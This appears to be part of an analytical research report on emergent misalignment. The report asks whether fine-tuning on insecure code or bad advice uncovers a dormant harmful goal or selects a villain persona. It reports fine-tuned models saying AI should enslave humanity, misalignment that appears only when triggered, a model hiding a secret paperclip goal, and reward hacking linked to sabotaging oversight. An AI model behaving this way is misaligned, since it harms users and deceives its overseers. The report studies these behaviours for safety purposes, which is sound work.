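In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley reported a real case that resembles the Pellow's example, though the behaviour was much worse. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. According to a Japanese-language press summary from Nature Asia, about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

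The 20% comes from eight questions that the team selected. The rate was about 6% on 48 other questions, which the team had registered in advance to check that the effect didn't depend on those eight. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, pointed out that this is hardly more than the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. But the effect has held up. Betley's team reports much higher rates on the 48 questions for the newer GPT-4.1 in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on sports tips were not about sport.

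The most informative part of the original experiment is a control in which the team fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In the original tests, this copy did not become broadly misaligned. So the code alone can't explain the effect, and it matters whether the user wanted the security hole.

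### Why the breadth looks like evidence

The 6,000 examples contain nothing about enslaving anyone, so the model must have got that idea from earlier training. This looks like the imagined case in which every copy of the shop model starts to promote the same 40 companies, though no conversation had mentioned them. One possible explanation is that the model already had a general ill will and the insecure code brought it out.

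But as with the 40 companies, all the complexity could be in what the model already knew. A model trained on a lot of fiction and forum posts can already write what a villain would say about humanity. Fine-tuning then only has to add a short piece of information, such as that this assistant is a villain. Marks and colleagues mention a similar result that involves no malice. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. This isn't good evidence that the model had a dormant wish to live in the nineteenth century.

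It is also doubtful that the misaligned models have any aim. When a referee asked how the effect related to misaligned goals, Betley's team replied in the *Peer Review File* that it had deliberately avoided saying the models had any. The bad behaviour did not seem to be directed at anything. For instance, it made no important difference whether a prompt used the words "you get points" or "you lose points". The usual tests also score one answer at a time, so they can't show whether a model that failed to harm a user in one way would try another. By the working definition of a goal, then, the model may simply have picked up a nasty way of talking, and this habit reading fits the founding experiment at least as well as the other two.

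In some related results, the models' behavior looks more purposeful. Betley's team cites OpenAI work in which fine-tuning on reward hacking (cheating on coding tasks to get a good score) made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Even if some misaligned models have a harmful aim, the evidence is against the simplest dormancy explanation, that safety training had hidden the aim and fine-tuning exposed it. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in base models, and the OpenAI researchers found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, to about the same degree as in the ordinary version. If safety training had been hiding the aim, models that never had such training should have shown it without being fine-tuned on bad examples.

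A referee objected that the test of base models was too close to the training data, because the models had to complete a template for a web page. But many of the completions had nothing to do with security holes. One included the advice "go hurt yourself" for a bored visitor.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with their persona selection model. According to this model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that output in reply to that input.

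Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious than an ordinary helpful programmer, but someone who writes the same code for a security class is not. If fine-tuning works roughly like updating odds, each unrequested security hole raises the odds that the Assistant is malicious. A requested one leaves them about the same, because honest and malicious assistants would both write it. This would explain why the control models, trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, did not become broadly misaligned.

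It also explains inoculation prompting, a technique for limiting what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A similar prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code made no difference. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

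Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation doesn't depend on characters. If a model gives a certain answer a probability of 1/64 without the prompt and 1/2 with it, the prompt reduces the loss from 6 bits to 1, leaving little for fine-tuning to correct. They saw the same effect with harmless traits. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" during training produced a model that answered in English, often in capitals.

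Emergent misalignment doesn't require harmful training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers to mathematics problems. After training on mildly wrong answers, 4% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong answers. Across mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the effect was larger the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers. Selection explains this well, since a person who states what he knows to be false is a liar, and liars may have other vices. If fine-tuning released a stored wish to harm people, it would be odd for wrong mathematics answers to release it so effectively.

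Tan and colleagues also produced some misalignment by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in such answers. That comes close to assuming what needs explaining, because liking bad recorder music isn't known to go with malign intent.

A more serious problem for selection comes from a later test of the control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the insecure code with educational requests, does become misaligned if the test question contains cues from those requests, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. In models trained with inoculation prompts, prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt can also bring out the misalignment, even if they mean the opposite. If the model were inferring what character to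 play, an innocent purpose should make a malicious character less likely. The cues seem to work partly through their resemblance to the training data.

These models have bad behaviour that appears only when triggered, so something close to dormancy is possible in a language model. But in this case the researchers know that the behaviour came from their own fine-tuning.

#### Was the persona latent?

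Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI comes closest to saying that the bad aims were dormant before fine-tuning. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), he proposes that models trained on insecure code "amplify a latent misaligned persona" that prefers such code, more than they learn misalignment from it. He argues that a low-rank adapter has little room to build anything new, so it has to strengthen features the model already has. If so, misalignment should be greatest at middling ranks, because an adapter of very low rank would learn too little and one of very high rank could learn the narrow task without amplifying the persona.

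Cundy fine-tuned a model at 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, three times each, and misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. But he warns that only about 2% of answers were misaligned, that two questions produced most of the effect, and that it did not disappear at high ranks. Using their bad-advice data, Turner and colleagues found up to 21.5% misaligned answers with a single rank-1 adapter and up to 36% with full fine-tuning. So a tight limit on the adapter isn't what causes emergent misalignment.

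Even a clear peak would have shown only that small adapters reuse what is in the model, which could be the ability to portray a malicious programmer rather than a latent aim. In the shop example, the equivalent is the model's existing ability to write a fictional salesman. That ability is readiness, unless the salesman's aims were already influencing the Assistant's replies.

### Predicting the damage in advance

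Two recent studies show that the original model contains information about where misalignment will appear after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a more harmful answer.

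Li and colleagues use this to argue against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona. When they instructed four models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for copies of the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. This is good evidence against a complete switch. But the correlation under evil prompting was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so there is no single typical pattern to compare with fine-tuning. A defender of selection could also argue that the model learns to act evil mainly in settings like those of the training data.

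The format of the data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed their form, for example by rewriting medical advice as small pieces of code, misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, mostly because the answers in the two datasets differed in length. The speed of the change is therefore weaker evidence that the bad behaviour had been a thin layer over an intact good character.

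In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a fine-tuned model's alignment score on each test question from the original model's activations. They recorded these activations before the original model began to answer and measured how far they extended along 150 random directions. A simple statistical model using these measurements accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, and it worked with activations from the base model as well as from the chat model.

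These measurements capture how the model represents a question, not what it is trying to achieve, so they don't find the bad aim in advance. In the shop example, one could predict before fine-tuning that questions about carpets would attract more recommendations for Pellow's than questions about grief, because the carpet questions are more like the 100 conversations. The prediction would be just as accurate if the conversations created the goal from nothing. Zhang and colleagues also note that the original model can't be the whole explanation, since copies fine-tuned on different datasets go wrong on different questions.

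If each dataset released the same dormant aim, the resulting models should also behave badly in similar ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Some of that variety may come from the models rather than the data, but it is a reason to doubt any explanation that treats misalignment as a single thing that fine-tuning releases.

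### The broad lesson may be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. The two lessons fit the training data equally well, because every example is about medicine. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn the broad lesson because it is easier to reach. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the broad lesson scores better on measures of efficiency and stability, which roughly means that it achieves more for a given change in the weights and survives disturbance better.

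Zhang and colleagues looked for an easy way to make a model learn the narrow solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size rose and fell during training. They found no meaningful example of a run that fitted the training data at least as well as the others but did less harm elsewhere. Other changes to training might still work, since they varied only the step-size schedule.

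The fine-tuning data affects where misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Training on the harmless recipes penalized being harmful everywhere, so the model learned to be harmful in contexts related to fish. Nothing in the data for Betley's experiment penalized being harmful everywhere.

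The shop's 100 conversations have the same gap. None shows the assistant answering a question about history without mentioning Pellow's, so training doesn't penalize promoting the shop on every topic. The promotion may therefore have spread to the First World War more because of what the conversations left out than because of an interest in sales that existed before fine-tuning.

On Soligo and colleagues' account, whatever makes the broad lesson easier must already be in the weights before fine-tuning. This report calls that a readiness. The account would support dormancy only if the broad solution were easy because the model was already being pulled towards harm. It could equally be easy because "bad" is a simpler category than "bad when the topic is medicine". In that case, the readiness isn't specifically for evil, and much the same explanation applies to the spread of archaic bird names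 to nineteenth-century geography.

### Damage to the cast of characters

Another possibility is that harmful fine-tuning degrades a model's ability to represent different characters and keep each one consistent, as Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had four models play 100 characters and answer each item of a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared each original model with one copy fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code.

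After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The characters also contradicted themselves more. Measured consistency fell by an average of 75% across the four models, but it fell by 60% in the copies trained on secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The models remained generally competent. None did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without a mistake.

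Costa and Vicente offer this as a supplement to persona selection, and that seems right. Damage could explain why a fine-tuned model behaves erratically, and why 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not misaligned. It doesn't explain why the other 20% were malicious, since a damaged model could just as easily be dull or confused. Nor does it explain the educational control, since the same code should do much the same damage whoever asked for it.

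But some broad misalignment does seem to occur because fine-tuning weakens what post-training put in place. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where users vote on answers. The most down-voted answers produced more broad misalignment, but the most up-voted ones also produced some. It is hard to see how a good chemistry answer would suggest a malicious character. Fine-tuning on almost anything may have some of this weakening effect.

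Of the three explanations, damage has the least to do with a dormant goal. If the boundaries between characters blurred in the shop model, the assistant might sometimes talk like a salesman, mentioning bargains and special offers. It would not steadily prefer Pellow's to every other shop, and such a pattern would fit the habit reading best.

### Is a villain the model can play a dormant goal?

Suppose selection is broadly right, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes the Assistant more like the villains the model has learned to write. The aims of those villains were then in the model in some sense before fine-tuning. (It is a further question whether such an aim would belong to the model or only to the character.)

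Being able to play a villain is just an ability unless a little training is enough to turn the Assistant into that villain, in which case it is part of a readiness. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a little training is enough. The villain's aims would be a dormant goal only if they already influenced the Assistant and something was suppressing them. Safety training was the most obvious candidate for what suppressed them, but experiments on models without safety training have ruled it out.

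The best reply in defense of dormancy is that simulating a character takes more than describing it. To write a convincing schemer, the model has to work out what would advance the scheme. Fine-tuning might connect this existing ability to the Assistant without building anything new. But Marks and colleagues describe the ability to simulate characters as a sort of "meta-agency", which the model can use for whatever goals a character has. If they are right, fine-tuning gives that ability a new goal.

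#### The secret goal of making paperclips

Marks and colleagues give an example that tests this argument. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned how to keep the conversation away from the subject, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

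Given a sentence that required a secret goal, the model supplied a stock one from writing about AI takeover, in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. A novelist might complete "The butler's terrible secret was" in much the same way. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged this goal. On a quick reading, the completion still looks like a confession, and it even seems to pass the test that a trigger must not supply the target, since nobody had mentioned paperclips.

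So the test needs to be applied with care. The researchers' opening said that there was a secret goal, and the model completed it with the most typical example, paperclips, using its knowledge of stories. To show a dormant goal, researchers would have to find that something in the model was already directed at paperclips before anyone wrote that opening. For example, they could give the model an office to run, without mentioning secrets, and see whether it bought more paperclips than it needed. They could also change the opening to "my secret fear of". If the model then produced an equally stock fear, that would be further evidence that it was filling in a blank.

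Emergent misalignment may work in a similar way, except that the change lasts. The 6,000 fine-tuning examples take the place of the unfinished sentence. They show an assistant that harms people who trust it, and the model adds the opinions that usually go with that behavior.

#### Fine-tuning adds something too

The comparison would be exact if fine-tuning only changed the probability the model assigns to each character it could play. Marks and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and consider it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. Some researchers have found internal features in post-trained models that the base models lack, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. Post-trained models also behave differently from pure text predictors, even when not writing as the Assistant.

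Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as if by a user, saying that a coin toss would decide the model's task. Heads meant a question about dice, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

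If fine-tuning can add preferences that the base model did not have, the malice in Betley's models could also be partly new. An existing aim might show itself as it did in the coin toss, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the outcome it preferred without any further training and without anyone asking what it wanted. Before GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, none of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. It could still have had a harmful tendency that was very rare or needed an unusual trigger, but the breadth of the later misalignment and the ease of producing it are not evidence that it did.

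## What do a model's internals show before fine-tuning?

A model's answers can't rule out a goal that never shows in them, so some researchers have looked inside the network. If they find a structure in the model before it is fine-tuned on bad examples, and amplifying that structure is enough to produce the bad behaviour, then some of what causes the behaviour was already in the weights and fine-tuning did not have to create it. If blocking the same structure during fine-tuning also prevents the behaviour, fine-tuning probably works through that structure.

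Experiments on emergent misalignment have produced both results. Given this evidence, these models very likely contained something relevant before fine-tuning, but it is much less clear that it was a goal.

### A villain feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model underlying OpenAI's GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to form in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-4o on bad advice and compared how active each feature was before and after, using 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers.

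The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. Ten stood out because turning any of them up made the original model give misaligned answers. Turning them down in the fine-tuned models improved those models' behavior. Very strong steering makes a model incoherent, so they limited its strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less.

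The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona". According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen laughing about the civilians they had shot at, a schemer in a piece of fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. In the chat version of GPT-4o, it is most active on prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions.

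Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and has no bad answers to copy. Some of the models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their private reasoning. A score contains very little information, so the researchers suggest training may draw on a representation the model already has. That seems right, though specifying a simple new aim also takes very little information.

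OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features whose activity fell most during fine-tuning. It reports that one of them is more active than any other feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and is also active on web pages that explain things in roughly ChatGPT's tone. Turning this feature back up in the misaligned models reduced misaligned answers to below 1% without making the models incoherent. So fine-tuning on bad advice both strengthens the villain persona and weakens the helpful assistant persona.

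One limitation of this method is that the researchers used misaligned models to decide which of 2.1 million features to examine. The villain feature was in GPT-4o before fine-tuning, but they identified it in hindsight.

### Removing and adding a persona

To avoid this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified the structure without using any misaligned model. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 14 billion parameters.

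Nadaf first had the model write a response under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran the model on this response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the response, repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of descriptions, and kept the four directions that best captured the differences. All combinations of these four directions form a subspace.

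Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, and then measured how far the four subspaces overlapped. If θ₁ to θ₄ are the angles between two of these subspaces, the overlap is

(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so two random subspaces of this size would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The actual average was 0.513, so the model seems to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in much the same way. Its representations of formal and casual writing are even more alike across the four fields, with an average overlap of 0.801. But the part that the persona subspaces share overlaps by only 0.182 with the part that the style subspaces share, so what the personas have in common is mostly not style.

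Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing a shared version of the subspace from its activations at every step. This is the ablation described earlier, applied to several directions at once:

h_new = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the persona to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. An AI judge scored the model's answers to 83 questions.

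| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | Same operation with a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice as usual | 27.7% | Not applicable |
| Removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed it only when the fine-tuned model answered | 36% fewer than without removal | No reduction |
| Added it to the original model, at increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% | No misaligned answers |

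At the highest of these strengths, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, and at least 98% of its answers were still coherent. This would be hard to explain if nothing in the original model had been relevant to the later behaviour. The random controls show that not every disturbance of this size has this effect.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had a much smaller effect than removing it during fine-tuning. The trained model may have had other ways to produce bad answers by then, or this kind of removal may be weaker. Nadaf's experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

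#### What the removal removed

With the subspace removed, the model did not learn the narrow lesson either. Nadaf's measure of how well it had learned to give bad advice in its own field fell from 0.902 to 0. So the experiment doesn't show that the subspace is what turns a narrow lesson into a broad one, since there was no narrow lesson left to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. (The measure is also not independent of the main result, because both use the same judge's scores for alignment.)

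The random control is also limited because it matched the number of dimensions removed but not how heavily the model uses them. Removing any heavily used subspace might disrupt training more than removing a random one, whatever the subspace represents. A better control would remove a subspace the model uses just as heavily, such as its representation of grammatical tense, but Nadaf did not run one.

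Another part of the study asks whether the very first step of fine-tuning already pushes the model towards broad misalignment. For each of a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf took one bad answer and one good answer and computed a margin:

M = average of [log p(bad answer) − log p(good answer)]

The margin M rises when bad answers become more probable relative to good ones. The first training step on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the same code with educational requests, as the persona selection model would predict. But a step on harmless chat data pointed even more directly towards a higher M. On a scale where 1 means exactly towards a higher M, harmless chat scored 0.0233, insecure code 0.0192, and a random step about 0.000003. Most of the initial increase in M therefore has nothing to do with bad intent.

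The models' later answers don't support the prediction either. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. Adding and removing the subspace had large effects on behaviour, so those results are much stronger than the evidence from the first step.

All of these results come from a single model. It had already been through post-training, so Nadaf can't say whether the structure came from pre-training or whether post-training created or sharpened it. The subspace also overlaps with the direction for the assistant persona, but removing only the part that doesn't overlap still prevented all misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on the overlap.

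### One thing or several?

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied larger, 32-billion-parameter models from the same family. They computed a direction from the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on its bad answers and on its good ones, then added it to a model that shared only pre-training with the first. For example, they moved a direction from a fine-tuned chat model into the raw base model.

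The transplant worked, but only slightly. On average, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% with a random direction. The average covers three training runs, because a fourth produced too few bad answers to compute a direction. On 20 new questions, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the transplanted direction and 3.4% with a random one.

The original chat model hardly responded to the transplanted direction. It gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, at a strength that was enough for another persona direction to produce them 11.5% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt built that other direction in the original chat model, without using any misaligned model. They suggest, but have not tested, that the transplanted direction includes components that fine-tuning created and that the original model doesn't treat as bad. If so, what was active after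 training was not quite the same as what had been there before.

#### The same data with a different method

When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat model on insecure code using low-rank adapters, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Surprisingly, only 0.3% were misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code, which can change every weight. That is about the same rate as after training on secure code.

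Their explanation, like Cundy's, starts from the idea that a small adapter has little room to build a special mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses the bad persona that the model can already represent. Full fine-tuning has enough room to build the mechanism and doesn't rely on the persona. Results from adapters of different sizes fit this account, since 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1 but only 1.3% at rank 64. But a larger adapter also learns more from the same number of examples, so rank may not be the only cause.

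The training data also matters. After training on bad medical advice, about 25% of the chat model's answers were misaligned with adapters and 22% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt propose that bad medical advice is already close to broad misalignment in the model's representations, so that even full fine-tuning, which can change all of the model's weights, produces broad misalignment.

#### Pushing the wrong way

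Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from a bad persona while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Steering raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Steering away from random directions did not increase misalignment. If training simply activated an existing bad persona, steering away from that persona should have kept it inactive.

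The likely reason is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data favours an activation of 1 along the persona direction, and the experimenter subtracts 4 at every step. The weights then have to produce 5, and when the experimenter stops subtracting, the activation is 5 instead of 1. Removing the direction entirely, as Nadaf did, leaves no fixed offset for training to counteract. Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction while training adapters on insecure code, and this reduced misalignment.

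They also found that different kinds of bad data led to rather different directions. They measured the similarity between directions by cosine, after correcting for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. Two training runs on the same insecure code gave directions with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.84. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.27, and the other pairs of topics had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model made no real difference.

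Nadaf, by contrast, found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in almost the same direction. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measurements. The cosine between Drake and Eberstadt's directions for financial and sports advice is 0.57 without the correction and 0.04 with it. It is too early to conclude that these models have one persona or that they have four.

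It seems more accurate to describe the model as ready to portray bad characters than as having one dormant goal. It already has the material for such characters, and training uses it when that is the easiest way to fit the examples. The idea that bad data activates one fixed thing doesn't explain why the training method matters so much, or why each topic should have a largely different direction. Most of these results are still compatible with dormancy, since a dormant goal may need the right trigger, and full fine-tuning may have found another way to fit the insecure code.

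### Where the directions come from

So far, "pre-existing" has meant only that something existed before the bad fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tested their direction in the base model, where the misaligned answer scored higher on it than the aligned one in about 89% of pairs. They conclude that the direction predates post-training, but they don't claim that human text alone produced it, because pre-training text now includes writing by other AI assistants.

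*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tracked the directions for traits such as evil and humour through the training of OLMo-3. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to behave badly, so the experimenters gave it a description of a character called Alex, who wants to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do in various situations. To find the direction for evil, they compared the activations with those for a harmless Alex. After about 12 billion tokens, this direction was already nearly as effective as it would ever be, whereas the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could still steer the finished chat model.

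The helpful assistant also has origins in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that their Assistant Axis seems to encode properties of the Assistant and of the character types it draws on. GPT-4o's assistant feature is further evidence, since OpenAI found it with an autoencoder trained on the base model. If the villain feature showed that GPT-4o had a dormant wish to do harm, the assistant feature would also show that its base model had a dormant wish to help.

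#### From web pages to features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Clemens Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked what sort of text these features come from. They first looked for features that could make four open chat models misaligned. The strongest made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 such features.

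Many of the top pages were about villains, manipulation and domination, often on blogs and fan sites. Others were sarcastic or mocking but had no harmful subject. This does not prove that the features came from such pages, because a page can activate a feature without helping to create it. Vetter and colleagues also used a public collection of web pages rather than the training data, which the developers have not published.

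Fine-tuning models on the top pages made the intended feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. In the main tests, which paired cleaned-up pages with suitable questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Another AI model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these produced a highest rate of 10.8%, with only 5% of the fine-tuned model's answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had a smaller effect.

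Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. That would explain why training on examples in which the assistant answers like a villain is enough, while training on more text about villains isn't. It also fits the earlier case in which training connected a fictional salesman's aims to the assistant. But the difference could have less interesting causes, since web pages make poor answers to questions and text written by an AI model may be easier for another model to learn from.

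#### Changing what a model reads about AI

Finding out how pre-training text affects a model requires changing the text. *Alignment Pretraining* compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its content about AI. Each model was told that it was an AI assistant, given descriptions of situations, and asked to choose between a good action and a bad one in each.

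| Pre-training text | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added text described situations like those in the main questions but unlike those in the second set. The good examples helped with both sets, while the bad examples made no difference to the second. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time. The 45% for ordinary web text is therefore not evidence of malice, though it is far worse than 9%.

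Some of the benefit survived after all the models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. The experimenters suggest that extra exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If the text had instead given the model a dormant bad aim, post-training hid that aim unusually well.

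This is the clearest evidence that pre-training shapes how a model expects an AI assistant to act. This expectation matters a great deal when a developer turns the model into an assistant. Before then, it is an expectation about a kind of character, like the expectation that a pirate will seek treasure.

### What newly taught material leaves behind

If old structures are visible before fine-tuning, perhaps new material is visible afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They had each model and its original version read the openings of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations:

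δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

The web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the difference still reflected it. When the researchers translated δ into words, they got words such as "culinary" for the cake model. An AI agent with this information worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The Pellows' model would probably show traces of the shop even while processing text about volcanoes.

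The presence or absence of a clear trace does not reliably show whether training taught a model something new or brought out something old. Emergently misaligned models have clear traces, although they seem to use personas that existed before that training. One trained on risky financial advice produced words such as "stocks" and "investments" when processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace, even in models that still learned most of the false facts. Ordinary chat training, which changes a model's behaviour a great deal, left little or no trace.

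Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input is. The size of the trace would then depend mainly on how narrow the training data is. This is also a reason to be cautious about the persona experiments, because most of them use narrowly trained models, whose internal changes may be larger and simpler than those in a real assistant.

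### A concept or an aim?

These experiments found their directions using text in which someone was bad. Nadaf told the model that the speaker was reckless, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used a character who wanted to cause harm, and the villain feature in GPT-4o is most active when a villain is talking. A model needs some representation of such people to predict what they will say, so we should expect any good language model to have these directions, whether or not it has a harmful aim.

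The effect of these features on behaviour is harder to dismiss. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge, but amplifying the villain feature makes GPT-4o answer like a villain rather than talk about villains. A defender of dormancy could argue that a feature representing only the concept of a villain would not have this effect.

In Nadaf's experiment, the words were the same in both readings, so the subspace reflects who is talking, not what they are talking about. A language model's next word depends on its representation of the speaker. If a researcher changes that representation, the model will write what the new speaker would say. Directions for harmless traits, such as being rude or funny, also change how a model writes, but few people would conclude from this that a base model has a dormant goal of being funny.

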